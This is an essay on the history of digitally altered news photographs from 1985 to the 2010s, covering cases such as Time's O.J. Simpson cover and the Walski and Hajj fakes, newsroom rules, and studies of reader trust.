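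Whole Earth Review announced "the end of photography as evidence of anything" in July 1985. The story opens with an imaginary lawyer defending a man against a photograph that shows him in a motel bed with a woman who is not his wife. The lawyer argues that the photograph could be a fake and no one can prove otherwise, so the court cannot admit it. Brand and colleagues dated the speech "any day now". Brand also predicted that "very soon nearly everyone" would be retouching digitally.

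By 1995 the second prediction seemed correct, at least for publishers and for hobbyists with the right computer. *Intention and Artifice* (Mitchell, 1994) describes courts that still accepted photographs as evidence, despite the lawyer's argument, and often specified in detail how photographers should take them. The lawyer had overlooked the rule, adopted by judges a century earlier, that a witness must swear that the photograph is accurate. That rule never depended on forgery being difficult, and the witness becomes more important when forgeries are convincing.

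Kelly's part of the article has held up better than its title. He thought a hundred years of reliable photography had been an anomaly, and that from now on "You can't trust the medium; you can only trust the source". Habgood-Coote's only objection would be that this source-based trust was not new. Kelly expected a few publications to advertise their photographs as unaltered, much as grocers advertise apple juice as organic. By 1994 magazines were instead labelling some of their altered photographs.

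Brand also bet that within a year, National Geographic would have to promise in its own pages not to edit the content of its photographs electronically. Adkins made his promise three or four years later, and to an outside journalist rather than in the magazine. Brand was right about the direction but expected the change too soon, a common error in such forecasts.

George Wedding, director of photography at the Sacramento Bee, also told Lasica that the photograph as a record of fact "may no longer exist in three or four years". Lasica's article ran in 1988 and 1989, so that meant 1993 at the latest. Wedding said "may", but as a prediction about newspapers it failed. In 1998, the managing editor of the Vancouver Sun told Zisman, in *Seeing is no longer believing*, that his paper tried to avoid manipulation "at all costs", though it had no formal policy yet. He presumably still regarded its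 photographs as records.

In 1991, officials still thought a suspicious photograph was worth investigating, although Lasica had written that the 1980s were becoming the last decade in which photographs could count as evidence of anything. That July, a photograph appeared to show three American airmen, missing since the Vietnam War, alive in captivity. According to Mitchell, their families insisted that it was genuine, while officials suspected a hoax but still sent a ten-member team to Thailand to trace it. They eventually found the original, a 1923 picture of three Soviet farmers that a magazine had reprinted in 1989. Someone had added moustaches and replaced a banner praising collective farming with a cryptic placard. The families, like Mumler's sitters, had strong reasons to believe the picture was real.

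Mitchell, a professor at MIT, made the most careful argument of the period in *The Reconfigured Eye*. He starts with the philosopher Roger Scruton's point that you can paint an angel but can't photograph one, because a real object has to cause the photograph. Mitchell then ranks pictures by how many deliberate choices the maker put into them, with a freehand sketch at one end and an identity photograph taken to strict official specifications near the other. The fewer the choices, the better the picture is as evidence of what was in front of the lens. A digital picture can fall anywhere on this scale, and it may be hard to tell where. Mitchell concludes that "The referent has come unstuck", meaning that a picture is no longer reliably tied to the thing it shows.

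This was much too strong as a description of what audiences believe. In 2004, ten years after the edition in which it appeared, digital snapshots that American guards had taken at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq caused an international scandal and helped to convict several of the guards. But most of the chapter is about how to decide which photographs deserve belief, and a reader who followed its advice would believe many of them. Mitchell recommends checking whether the shadows, reflections and perspective are consistent, as Hull had done with Mumler's ghost. He also suggests asking whether the scene fits other known facts and tracing the picture's history.

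Some writers thought that the gloomier forecasts had come true. Dino Brugioni, a retired CIA photo analyst, wrote in a book on photo fakery that it had "made most of us doubters rather than believers" (quoted in Nextgov's *Sometimes seeing is not believing*, 1999). The reviewer complained that Brugioni should have interviewed editors and art directors. Interviews with readers would have been even more useful, because his claim is about the public. Without an earlier measurement to compare it with, his claim is no better evidence than the New York World's column of 1869.

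### The Libyan fighter photographs of January 1989

Four years after Whole Earth Review published its imaginary lawyer's argument, a diplomat made a similar one at the United Nations. On 4 January 1989, two US Navy fighters shot down two Libyan MiG-23s over the Mediterranean. Libya's ambassador, Ali Sunni Muntasser, said the planes had been unarmed and on a routine reconnaissance flight.

The next day the Pentagon released a cockpit video and a still picture from it. The Harvard Crimson's *Pentagon Says Libyan Jets Were Armed* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Dan Howard, said they showed four missiles on one of the MiGs. It also notes that the video was under 30 seconds long and not very clear. Howard called Muntasser a liar (Vinch, 1989, *Libyan envoy called a liar*). The US ambassador, Vernon Walters, then passed photographs around the Security Council and asked, "Do you think this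 is a bouquet of roses hanging under the wing?" Muntasser called them "completely fake" and "directed in the Hollywood manner".

Mitchell thinks that Muntasser accused the Americans of forgery, instead of dismissing the pictures as too blurred to mean anything, and that this reflects how strongly people presume that a photograph shows something real. But Stars and Stripes (1989) reports that Muntasser also argued that the pictures were unclear, quoting a newspaper's description of the video as blurred and indistinct. Muntasser also suggested that the Americans could have filmed MiGs in Vietnam and passed off the old footage as new, which would not have required a computer. The New York American had done much the same in 1913 with its photograph of children in the sea.

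Mitchell argues that anyone with a personal computer and cheap software could have faked such a picture in minutes, and that blurry pictures are the easiest to fake. That made the accusation technically plausible, but the reports mention no evidence from Muntasser that anyone had forged these pictures.

Writers now use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage someone gains by dismissing authentic evidence as fake. Muntasser probably gained little from his denial. Representatives of ten countries had condemned the American action before Walters spoke, and the Soviet ambassador objected that nobody had attacked American ships or aircraft, which did not depend on whether the MiGs were armed. The United States and Britain were expected to veto any resolution anyway. The reports contain no mention of the denial persuading anyone who did not already side with Libya. Howard and Walters clearly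 still expected a photograph to win an argument.

### Time's O.J. Simpson cover

At 2 a.m. on Saturday 18 June 1994, the Los Angeles police released a mug shot of O.J. Simpson, the former football star charged with murdering his former wife and her friend. Time and Newsweek both put it on their next covers. Newsweek ran it unaltered, but Time gave it to a freelance artist, Matt Mahurin, who had a few hours to turn it into a cover portrait on his computer.

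Mahurin darkened Simpson's skin and stubble, blurred the contours of his face and lightened the background, according to The Seattle Times' *Time Magazine Draws Fire For `Manipulated' O.J. Cover* (1994). He also shrank the police identification numbers, as The Moscow Times' *Time Magazine's OJ Art or Artifice* reports. The credit for a photo illustration was on the contents page and the original mug shot was at the start of the story, so a person looking at a newsstand could see neither.

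But people at a newsstand could compare Time's cover with Newsweek's. Merrill McLoughlin, co-editor of the rival U.S. News & World Report, said that if Time alone had used the mug shot, the public "probably would have believed that's exactly what the picture was". She was guessing about a competitor, but she was probably right. Two weeks earlier, Time had published a Mahurin portrait of the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung in the same style without a comparable scandal. Readers had no unaltered photograph of Kim beside it to compare, and darkening his face did not play on an American racial stereotype.

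Many of the complaints were about race. Sheila Stainback, vice president of the National Association of Black Journalists, asked why Simpson "had to be darker" and said the cover fitted the portrayal of black men as menacing. Benjamin Chavis, head of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said Time had made him look like "some kind of animal". Others objected to any alteration of a news photograph. John Durniak, a former photo editor at Time, said that a picture became false "the minute you touch it". These critics were mostly journalists and public figures, so their anger is weak evidence of how many ordinary readers felt deceived. It suggests that the critics themselves still expected a news photograph to be a record, nine years after Whole Earth Review had declared that idea finished.

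Time's staff had encouraged that expectation. In 1985 the magazine's chief of operations, Jerrad Lelievre, told Kelly that "Time does not mess with or doctor photographs". He said technicians might use the Scitex on a face, but only to make sure the flesh tones looked correct. The magazine had no written guidelines, just a standing policy from senior staff. A few years later Lasica listed Time among magazines that had combined separate photographs of people into what looked like a single cover shot.

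A spokeswoman first called it "irresponsible and insulting" to describe the Simpson cover as intentionally misleading or racist. The managing editor, James Gaines, was more apologetic in the 4 July issue, writing in Time's *To Our Readers* (1994) that he had "never been so wrong" about how a cover would be received and that he deeply regretted any offence. According to the Bronx Documentary Center's *OJ*, newsstand copies were quietly replaced with ones carrying the unaltered picture. Gaines did not mention the replacement in his column.

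In his apology, he regretted the offence but not the alteration, which he thought had raised a police mug shot to the level of art "with no sacrifice to truth". The only fault he conceded was that readers couldn't tell at once that the cover was a photo illustration. A label might have fixed that, but it would have left Stainback's question open.

Time didn't always get the blame for its darkened cover. In a 1998 article on altered pictures, Zisman attributes it to Newsweek. Readers can judge photographs by who publishes them only if they remember who published the altered ones.

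## News organisations write and enforce rules on altered photographs, 1990 to 2015

In 1990, four years before Time darkened O.J. Simpson's face, the Associated Press banned altered news photographs in writing. The agency, which supplies pictures to newspapers around the world, was replacing its chemical darkrooms with computers, and its executive photo editor, Vincent Alabiso, sent the staff a memo on what they could do with the new equipment.

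### What the first rules allowed

Nieman Reports prints the memorandum in full. Alabiso wrote that the content of a photograph would "NEVER be changed or manipulated in any way". Staff could crop a picture, lighten or darken parts of it, and remove dust spots and scratches. They had to keep colour adjustments "minimal" and mention any abnormal colour in the caption. Anyone in doubt had to ask a senior editor.

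The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), the professional body for American news photographers, wrote its own statement the same year. According to iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*, the association approved the statement in November 1990, revised it in July 1991 and put it in its bylaws in June 1995. Wilson and Poynter (2002) both date the statement to 1991, which is probably the date of the revision. The NPPA called it wrong to alter content "in any way that deceives the public". This is looser than Alabiso's ban because it does not forbid an altered picture that fools no one, such as a clearly labelled photo illustration.

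Newspapers borrowed freely from these texts. The Journal News, in New York State, copied most of the AP memorandum, replacing the AP's name with its own. Its version appears in Consumer Reports' *Photo Manipulation Policies* (2013), a collection of 38 policies, mostly from newspapers. The New York Times told its staff not to add, remove, rearrange or reverse anything in a picture of a real scene. Many of the policies in the collection are dated 25 September 2003, which is when the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, posted them online. Newspapers may have written their rules years earlier.

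In 1995 Tom Wheeler and Tim Gleason of the University of Oregon proposed tests for deciding which altered pictures needed a warning and how prominent it should be. An extract from their article, which Vallaeys (1998) reproduced for a Stanford course, lists five. Editors first check whether the picture shows anything more or less than the photographer saw through the viewfinder, and whether anyone used a technique outside what readers understand as normal news practice. If so, the picture may be "photofiction". They then judge whether the fiction is obvious, as it was when Spy magazine put a pregnant Bruce Willis on its cover. If it isn't, the publication must disclose it. How prominently depends on how seamless the work is and on whether the fiction is the point of the picture. Wilson lists only four tests, omitting the last.

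Wheeler and Gleason thought a few words in the credit line would have been enough when Rolling Stone erased a pistol from its Don Johnson cover. They were harder on New York Newsday, which in 1994 filled its front page with a composite of the rival figure skaters Tonya Harding and Nancy Kerrigan on the ice together, before they had met there. The caption called it a composite, but the invented meeting sold the paper. Newsday's editor seems to have agreed with the criticism. According to Frank, in *Altered Photos Break Public’s Trust in Media*, his reaction was "Uh-oh" when he saw the page the next morning.

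The tests depend heavily on what readers already know about how photographers and editors work. Wheeler and Gleason guessed, perhaps correctly, that most consumers knew magazines touched up fashion models ("we suspect", they wrote).

### The darkroom principle

Most of these rules were based on the principle that staff may do on a computer whatever was acceptable in a darkroom. Photographers made prints by shining light through a negative onto paper that turned darker the more light it received. They could keep part of a print lighter by shading it, which they called dodging, or make part of it darker by giving it extra light, which they called burning. The AP and many newspapers allowed both by name.

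The principle worked well for content, since everyone understood that it ruled out adding a person or removing a lamp post. It was much less useful for tone and colour. A photographer who burns a background until it is black removes everyone standing there without moving or copying any pixels, and photographers had routinely done this with film. *Practices of Manipulation by Professional Photojournalists* (Booraem, 2005) surveyed people who had worked with both film and digital photographs, and they said that burning down an area to steer the viewer's eye had been common practice. The AP's wording also loosened. In 1990 Alabiso permitted "black-and-white toning", but the version the AP gave Poynter in 2003 as the 1990 statement permits "toning" of any kind.

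Campbell (2014), in *The Integrity of the Image*, a study for the World Press Photo contest, argues that the principle was never sound, because skilled printers could fake almost anything in a darkroom, and that digital cameras have made it obsolete. Each point on a camera's sensor measures only brightness, through a red, green or blue filter. Software fills in the two missing colours from neighbouring points. If the four nearest green readings are 38, 42, 44 and 36, for example, it uses their average, 40. Because software calculates two-thirds of the colour values this way, and the photographer or the camera's programmers must choose the contrast and colour balance, Campbell concludes that a digital photograph has no original.

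Campbell's argument goes too far when applied to a picture's content. The raw file still records whether there was a man beside the wall, and an editor can check a suspicious picture against it. Campbell has a point about tone and colour, since a raw file doesn't determine how dark the shadows should be.

He collected information from 45 professionals in 15 countries. All rejected adding or removing content and accepted "minor" changes of tone, but none could say where minor ended and excessive began. They worked for leading organisations and were describing their own standards, so their answers are good evidence of the profession's beliefs but weaker evidence of its practice.

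### Brian Walski's composite from Iraq

On 30 March 2003 Brian Walski of the Los Angeles Times photographed British soldiers and frightened civilians near Basra, in southern Iraq. He then joined the left side of one picture to the right side of another on his laptop. Johnston (2003) recounts in *Digital Deception* that Walski sent the composite to Los Angeles with 12 other photographs, and that the Times and the Hartford Courant put it on their front pages the next day. A Courant employee noticed that several people in the background appeared twice. The Times's director of photography, Colin Crawford, reached Walski by satellite phone. Walski confessed, and Crawford fired him.

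The Los Angeles Times told readers about the alteration on its website on the evening of 1 April and in print the next day. Its *Editor's Note* ran with the composite and both originals, so readers could see what Walski had done. Frank points out that the soldier has the more dramatic pose in one original, while a man carrying a child is more prominent in the other. Walski had told the paper that he wanted to improve the composition, but the soldier and the man seem to be dealing with each other only in the composite.

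Walski altered his picture 13 years after the AP and the NPPA wrote their rules. Kenny Irby of the Poynter Institute told Johnston that he knew of no earlier case in which a photographer had done this in the field on deadline. Photographers may have obeyed the rules until then, but Pete Souza of the Chicago Tribune, which had also run the picture, wondered how many others had done the same and not been caught. The way Walski was caught gives some support to Souza's doubt, because editors at three large newspapers had passed the picture and the alteration was discovered only because he had left duplicate people in it.

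Irby also wanted to know whether the Times had shown its photographers the rules before sending them out. Walski said that would have made no difference, telling Johnston, "There are no gray areas here."

### Patrick Schneider's skies

Patrick Schneider, of the Charlotte Observer in North Carolina, made edits that were neither clearly allowed nor clearly banned. He darkened parts of his photographs so heavily that in some of them the background disappeared. Officials of a photography contest withdrew three of his awards, saying he had changed the pictures' content. Wilson dates the withdrawal to two years after Walski's firing, but Booraem's 2005 thesis cites a 2003 report of it.

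Many photographers in Booraem's study thought that the officials had singled Schneider out for doing what others did. They had reason to think so, since the AP explicitly allowed the technique he had used. Booraem concluded that photographers had become more careful with computers than they had been in darkrooms, partly because altered pictures drew scrutiny when they were discovered. But she relied on photographers' own accounts of their habits, and few people would admit to having grown careless.

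By September 2003 the Observer's rules said that photographers could not "under any circumstance" darken a background until it disappeared, or alter the colours of the original scene. In July 2006 the paper fired Schneider for turning a brownish sky bright orange in a photograph of a firefighter. The change hid nothing, but it broke the rule on colour. The Observer's rules were much more specific than the AP's, and most newspapers had nothing like them.

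### Adnan Hajj, Allan Detrich and the limits of editing

A few weeks later bloggers noticed repeating patterns in the smoke over Beirut in a Reuters photograph. Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelance photographer covering the war between Israel and Hezbollah, had copied part of the plume to make the damage look worse. Reuters then found that he had also turned one flare falling from an Israeli fighter jet into three. The agency dropped him and removed all 920 of his photographs from its database, according to Press Gazette's *Reuters says second Lebanon picture was faked* (2006).

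Reuters already banned doctored pictures. Its editor-in-chief, David Schlesinger, told The Independent that doctoring had "always been explicitly a sacking offence", but the agency's checks had failed. Newswatch's *Reuters says freelancer manipulated Lebanon photos* (2006) reports that Reuters had relaxed its procedures to get war pictures out quickly, and that since 12 July Hajj had sent 43 photographs straight to the global desk instead of through an editor in Beirut. Reuters then required a senior editor to review pictures from the region and dismissed its chief photographer for the Middle East. Reuters (2007) announced that by January 2007 it had appointed a new chief photographer and tightened its editing.

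The bloggers had a political motive. CJR's *Reuters Takes a Hit in the War* (2006) credits the discovery to about a hundred sharp-eyed people on the American right who already distrusted the mainstream press. They were right about Hajj, but people who look only for fakes that embarrass their opponents cannot replace a picture desk.

A case in Ohio the following year gives a rare indication of how many doctored images one photographer could get past his editors. Allan Detrich of the Toledo Blade, a former Pulitzer Prize finalist, submitted nearly 80 in 14 weeks. He removed distracting objects from many of them and added a basketball to one. The Blade learned of the problem from Donald Winslow, who wrote for the NPPA, and Detrich resigned in April 2007. Because a newspaper could miss that many from one photographer, the few famous cases can't show how often photographers broke the rules.

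### How many newsrooms had a written rule

Some 23 years after Alabiso's memorandum, most of the professionals in Wilson's survey did not report having a written policy. He questioned 829 people after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, including 283 professionals, 51 college photojournalists and 57 college advisers or instructors. Only 40% of the professionals and 17% of the college respondents said their company had a policy limiting alteration. Wilson recruited them through the mailing lists and social media of journalism associations, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most of their colleagues. Some may also have worked under a policy they had never seen.

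Campbell likewise found that organisations relied on custom more often than on written codes, even in North America. He received only two written policies from outside the continent. But his respondents described their customs in nearly the same terms as the codes, so a newsroom without a written code did not necessarily allow fakes.

Not every news organisation followed the custom. The day after the bombing, the New York Daily News ran a front-page photograph of an injured woman. It had made an editorial decision to remove the visible broken bones in her leg. Its spokesman defended this as sensitivity to the victims and said that other media should have been as sensitive. Only 18% of the professionals in Wilson's survey found the change acceptable. It would have clearly violated Alabiso's memorandum, and in January 2014 the AP dismissed the photographer Narciso Contreras for removing an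 object from a picture.

### Paul Hansen and the forensic analysts

In 2013 World Press Photo, the best-known contest in photojournalism, gave its main award to Paul Hansen of the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter. His picture shows relatives in Gaza carrying two children killed in an Israeli missile strike. That May the forensics analyst Neal Krawetz claimed that Hansen had assembled it from several photographs.

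World Press Photo commissioned an independent analysis from Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, and his business partner Kevin Connor. They found retouching of colour and tone but no sign of compositing, and called Krawetz's analysis "deeply flawed", according to the American public radio station WUKY (2013). They also disputed his argument about shadows (PetaPixel, *Forensics Analyst Claims That the World Press Photo Winner is a Composite*, 2013). When the sun is the only light, lines joining points on an object to the matching points of its shadow should all meet at one spot in the picture. Krawetz had inferred the sun's height from that spot. Farid and Connor replied that the spot can fall anywhere in the frame, even below the ground, depending on which way the camera faces.

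Another expert, Eduard de Kam, compared the winning picture with the raw file and found that Hansen had lightened some areas and darkened others. Hansen said he had used "the same file - developed over itself". He seems to have processed one exposure in more than one way and layered the results. He had not broken the AP's rule on content, but critics still complained that the picture looked overprocessed, and the contest's rules were too vague to settle the dispute. Since 2009 World Press Photo had allowed retouching that followed "currently accepted standards in the industry". It commissioned Campbell's study in 2014 because nobody had established what those standards were.

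### World Press Photo starts checking everyone

From 2014 the World Press Photo contest required the original camera files for every entry in contention for its final round. That year the jury excluded 8% of the entries it checked. Press reports disagree on the share excluded in later years, partly because journalists counted different things. For 2015, TIME gave "up to 20%" and Poynter (2015) gave 22%, but both figures appear to describe the same 20 excluded entries. The contest's spokeswoman, in an e-mail quoted in iMediaEthics' *World Press Photo Entries*, divided the 20 by the 92 entries for which the contest had requested files. World Press Photo's *The 2016 Photo Contest* (2016) says that analysts examined 100 entries.

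The table uses the contest's annual reports, including World Press Photo (2017) and World Press Photo's *Technical Report 2018 Photo Contest* (2018). The percentages are calculated from the contest's counts.

| Contest year | Entries checked | Excluded for altered content | Excluded for tone or colour | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 2016 | 174 | 7 | 26 | 19% |
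| 2017 | 169 | 14 | 16 | 18% |
| 2018 | 159 | 20 | 4 | 15% |

TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year's Photojournalism Contest* put the 2016 share of manipulated entries at 16%, apparently because it left out four entries excluded for changes of hue. With those included, the share was barely lower than in 2015.

The contest rewrote its rules for 2016 and published videos showing what not to do. Photographers could no longer darken or lighten an area so much that it hid people or objects, or shift colours far from the original. The Observer had written much the same rule by 2003. Exclusions for altered content fell in 2016 but then rose, and by 2018 they made up a larger share of the entries checked than in 2015. Changes in procedure may account for some of the rise, since in 2018 the contest began excluding clear cases of cloning without a jury vote.

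One bad picture was enough to exclude an entry, which could be a story of up to ten or twelve pictures, so these figures don't mean that a fifth of news photographs were fakes. The contest described the removed details as small, often tiny, such as marks on skin or spots of reflected light. Some photographers said they had mistakenly sent in versions made for galleries. Still, more than one entry in seven failed every year from 2015 to 2018, even though the photographers were some of the best photojournalists in the world and knew that analysts would compare their files.

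### Whether punishment restored trust

Editors said they punished photographers to protect readers' trust. After firing Walski, Crawford told Poynter (2003) that the photographer had "violated our trust with our readers", and said he didn't know what the paper had left if readers couldn't rely on its honesty. Frank, who taught journalism ethics at Penn State University, thought the Times had acted so quickly in order to restore its credibility. He wrote that readers still believed news photographs despite the fakery, but offered no survey to support this.

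He also worried that people who hear about enough fakes will start to doubt real photographs, as some readers of the Los Angeles Times did. Poynter's *LAT says ‘suspicious’ Reuters photos weren’t manipulated* describes one who thought the hips of some ballerinas must be the work of a Photoshop expert, and another who suspected that a photograph from Baghdad was a composite. As far as the newspaper could tell, both pictures were authentic. Poynter asked whether the 2003 Walski scandal had made readers more suspicious, but a few letters aren't enough to tell without a count of similar letters from before it. The readers took their doubts to the newspaper itself, which suggests that they still expected an honest answer from it. They may have come to trust photographs in general less while still trusting the Times as a source.

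The Hansen affair is stronger evidence that a false accusation can do damage. British Journal of Photography's *World Press Photo controversy* reports 17,000 Facebook shares for one article that called the picture a fake, and 130 for World Press Photo's clarification. These figures exaggerate the gap, because other news outlets also reported that the analysts had cleared Hansen, and people can share an article without believing it. But many people probably saw the accusation and never saw the response.

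Mark Dolan, president of the NPPA, told Poynter in 2015 that the public would forget the names of dishonest journalists and remember only "that they were deceived". He may be right, but he had not surveyed readers, and none of the accounts of Walski, Hajj or Hansen mentions a survey of readers before and after the scandal.

Publicity about enforcement can also mislead people about how common fakes are. In 2014, World Press Photo received 98,671 pictures for its contest and disqualified 8% of the small group that reached the second-to-last round. Scienceline's *Is digital photography real?* (2016), by a writer who had grown suspicious of news photographs, says that World Press Photo disqualified 40% of all entries that year.

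## What readers said about altered news photographs after Photoshop

Editors who fired photographers to protect readers' trust had not measured that trust. From the mid-1990s, a few researchers, several of them graduate students, asked readers and viewers directly. Some tested whether people stopped believing the news after learning how digital editing works. Others asked which changes to a photograph readers would accept.

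### Whether learning about digital editing lowers belief

Messaris (1994), in *Visual Literacy vs. Visual Manipulation*, notes that debate about computer-altered photographs had centred on what viewers would believe once they knew that fabrication was possible. On Rini's view, showing people how easily software can fake a photograph should immediately make them less likely to believe photographs. Habgood-Coote's view implies a much smaller effect, because people would learn nothing from this about how newspapers use the software.

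*The credibility of news photography in the digital age* (Vernon, 1997) describes a quasi-experiment (an experiment without full random assignment) on ordinary media consumers. Vernon compared the effects of seeing published examples of digitally altered photographs, watching a videotaped demonstration of the techniques, and doing both. The groups' ratings of news photography hardly differed, but all the groups agreed that its credibility was declining and that digital technology threatened it.

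Participants may have learned little from the videotape because they already knew about altered photographs. By 1997 Photoshop had been on sale for seven years, and Time had published its darkened portrait of O.J. Simpson three years earlier. The participants' agreement that credibility was declining is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because they were describing a trend, probably with other people in mind. Someone who trusted their own newspaper as much as ever could have agreed.

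Fahmy and Wanta (2005), in *Testing priming effects*, showed people a video about how easily Photoshop alters photographs, a printed explanation, or both. According to Stavchansky (2007), in *Acquiring Knowledge of Digital Video Manipulation Techniques*, people who watched only the video found news less believable, but those who got both found it more believable. If knowing about the technique reduced belief, learning more about it shouldn't have increased belief. Fahmy and Wanta suggest that the combination may have made people less receptive to the message.

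Stavchansky's own experiment, which is easier to assess, concerned television news rather than photographs, though video is a series of still pictures and the same techniques work on both. Students at the University of Texas at Austin watched a silent video showing footage before and after it was altered, with changes to details such as the colour of a necktie, a skyline and the words on a poster. They then rated television news from 1 to 5, using a standard set of questions about whether news is fair, unbiased, complete, accurate and trustworthy. Higher numbers mean that students found the news less credible. Other students gave ratings without seeing the video first, and p is the probability that the two groups' ratings would differ by at least as much as they did if the video had no effect.

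| Students | With the video | Without it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, all 68 | 3.45 | 3.26 | 0.17 |
| In person, 22 who trusted government officials | 3.26 | 2.80 | 0.02 |
| In person, 25 who distrusted them | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.99 |
| Online, all 721 | 3.46 | 3.39 | 0.12 |
| Online, 188 who trusted government officials | 3.20 | 3.06 | 0.06 |
| Online, 309 who distrusted them | 3.77 | 3.63 | 0.04 |
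| Online, 405 undergraduates | 3.48 | 3.33 | 0.02 |
| Online, 316 graduate students | 3.44 | 3.46 | 0.74 |

Stavchansky states in the abstract that students who learned the techniques found television news less credible. The comparisons of all the students don't establish this, because chance could easily have produced either gap. The online result is more informative because its sample of 721 can rule out a large effect. Its data fit anything from a very slight gain in credibility to a loss of about 0.16 points.

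The results for smaller groups need even more caution, because dividing a sample in enough ways will produce some differences by chance. In person, the video seemed to sway only students who trusted government officials. Online, it had about the same small effect on students who trusted officials and students who distrusted them, so the in-person pattern was probably due to chance. The online result for undergraduates is more believable, because the gap was about as big in the in-person experiment, which included only undergraduates. The video may therefore have lowered undergraduates' ratings of television news by roughly a seventh of a point and left graduate students' ratings unchanged.

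These experiments slightly favour Habgood-Coote's view over Rini's. Stavchansky's students already leaned towards doubt without the video, with average ratings above the midpoint of 3. A proper test of Rini's prediction would have required people who had never heard of digital retouching, such as most newspaper readers in 1982.

### Which alterations readers accept

In a survey published in 2001, Edgar Huang of the University of South Florida asked readers about altered pictures. According to Wilson's summary, readers objected far more to changes in hard news photographs than in other kinds, and said that nobody should alter documentary pictures. They also worried about where editors would stop once they started. One reader wanted to open a newspaper and know that a picture showed "what took place at that point".

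Huang's readers expected publications to tell them about any digital alteration. Fahmy, Fosdick and Johnson (2005), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, add that whether readers accepted an alteration depended partly on whether they knew about it, so Huang recommended that the media disclose more. Magazine editors saw little need for new ways to disclose alterations. The readers' wish for disclosure suggests that they hadn't given up on photographs as records, since a notice about one unreliable picture would be of little use to someone who assumed they all were.

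Joseph Gosen of the Reno Gazette-Journal and Jennifer Greer of the University of Nevada, Reno, tested how the amount of alteration affects a news photograph's credibility. In their quasi-experiment, as described in *Visual Communication 2001 Abstracts* (2012) from AEJMC, an American association of journalism teachers, each person saw one of five versions of a photograph. The more heavily the researchers had altered the picture, the less credible people found it. According to Fahmy and colleagues, who cite the version of the study published in 2002, readers tolerated minor work such as dodging and burning.

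A low credibility score could mean that people spotted an alteration or that they disapproved of one they knew about. Gosen and Greer's participants probably knew about the alterations, because those familiar with imaging software tolerated them more, and people can hardly tolerate a change they haven't noticed. If so, the scores are better evidence of what readers think editors should do than of whether a good fake would fool them.

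In *Do readers believe what they see?*, Oriez (2009) surveyed a random sample of the public about their local daily newspaper, so his results are a better guide to ordinary readers than Stavchansky's. The readers mostly agreed with professional photographers about which alterations were acceptable, but were less willing to accept dodging and burning. Newsrooms had based their rules on what photographers did in darkrooms. By 2009 many readers had probably never been in one, so rules that seemed obvious to picture editors may have sounded to them like excuses.

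Many of Oriez's readers also thought that drastic manipulation happened far more often than it did. They had apparently overcorrected, since their beliefs were less accurate than those of someone who assumed that the paper hardly ever faked a picture. But it is hard to be sure how often manipulation happened, because editors can miss many fakes, as Allan Detrich's editors did at the Toledo Blade.

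Oriez found no correlation between familiarity with imaging software and trust in news pictures, even though people who use Photoshop know how easily pictures can be altered. Stavchansky found none between familiarity with video software and ratings of television news, in person or online. In Gosen and Greer's study, however, people with more familiarity were more tolerant of editing. Perhaps people who have removed red eyes from many family snapshots come to see editing as ordinary work rather than a sign of deceit.

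Yao, Perlmutter and Liu (2017), in *What are Shaping the Ethical Bottom Line?*, likewise name Photoshop use and knowledge among the main influences on whether young readers accept altered news photographs. The others are how credible they find the media and how common they think alteration is. If many readers overestimate how common it is, as Oriez's did, some may accept alterations that a picture editor would fire someone for, because they wrongly believe that every newspaper makes them.

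People can also accept an edit in a particular case that they would reject in principle. After the Boston Marathon bombing, The Atlantic's website blurred the face of Jeff Bauman, who had lost both legs, in a photograph of people wheeling him away. In Wilson's survey, 71% of college photojournalists found the blurring acceptable, compared with 36% of professionals. Yet 94% of the students also agreed that editors should go no further than routine cropping, colour correction, and dodging or burning. If the same students answered both questions, at least 65% accepted both the rule and a clear breach of it. These trainee journalists had presumably thought about ethics more than most readers. They made an exception for a humane edit that was plain to see, but a survey covering only the rule would have missed it.

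### Doubting photographs and believing one of them

Gosen and Greer measured people's trust in a particular photograph, in photography in general and in the news media. Heavier alteration lowered trust in the photograph they saw, but their opinions of photography and the news media depended more on their age, income and education than on which version they had seen. Fahmy and colleagues report that people with higher incomes thought photographs less real and the media less credible, while older people trusted the media less. These general opinions seem to have been fairly settled before the experiment, and seeing one altered photograph did little to change them.

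Doubting photographs in general also doesn't seem to protect people from being misled by a particular one. Live Science's *Fake Photos Alter Real Memories* describes a study of 299 people, by researchers from the University of California, Irvine, and the University of Padua, in which doctored photographs altered people's memories of public events. The study took place after the Walski affair, when most participants must have known that software could alter a photograph, but that knowledge helps only if people think of it while looking at the picture.

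Media students don't reliably apply what they know either. Messaris describes a 1973 experiment in which students in introductory radio, television and film classes watched a politician in a newscast. Some saw him from slightly below, which made him look more powerful, some from slightly above, and some at eye level. The researchers then asked directly about the camera angles. Of the 78 students who had seen the high or low versions, only 13 showed any awareness of the angle, even though it is one of television's simplest devices and they had chosen to study the medium. Messaris warns that others may have noticed the angle without knowing how to describe it, and a low camera angle isn't the same as a faked image.

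Gallup found a similar split between general and particular judgments of news stories. *Public Remains Skeptical of News Media* (Gillespie, 2003) reports that only 36% of Americans in May 2003 thought news organisations got the facts straight. A quarter of the sample had been personally involved in something that became a news story, and 78% of that group said the coverage was mostly accurate. They were judging events they knew about first-hand, whereas the general question asked for an opinion of the press.

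The two answers needn't conflict. If 22% of stories are mostly wrong, a reader can fairly say that the press is often inaccurate and still reasonably believe the next story. Similarly, someone who tells a pollster that photographs can't be trusted may be sensibly referring to the fakes among them, and will probably still believe nearly every photograph in the morning paper. A poll that recorded only that statement would greatly overstate the loss of trust.

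### Trust in the press from 1985 to 2003

Some writers have used falling trust in the press in place of the missing figures on trust in photographs. Fahmy and colleagues open their article by listing Photoshop among the causes of the "recent well-documented slide in public trust in the media". They don't test this claim, and the Gallup figures don't fit it very well. Gallup asked whether news organisations get the facts straight or whether their stories and reports are often inaccurate.

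| Poll | Get the facts straight | Often inaccurate | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| August 1985 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| January 1988 | 44% | 48% | 8% |
| May 1988 | 48% | 43% | 9% |
| August 1988 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| August 1989 | 54% | 44% | 2% |
| July 1998 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| December 2000 | 32% | 65% | 3% |
| February 2003 | 39% | 58% | 3% |
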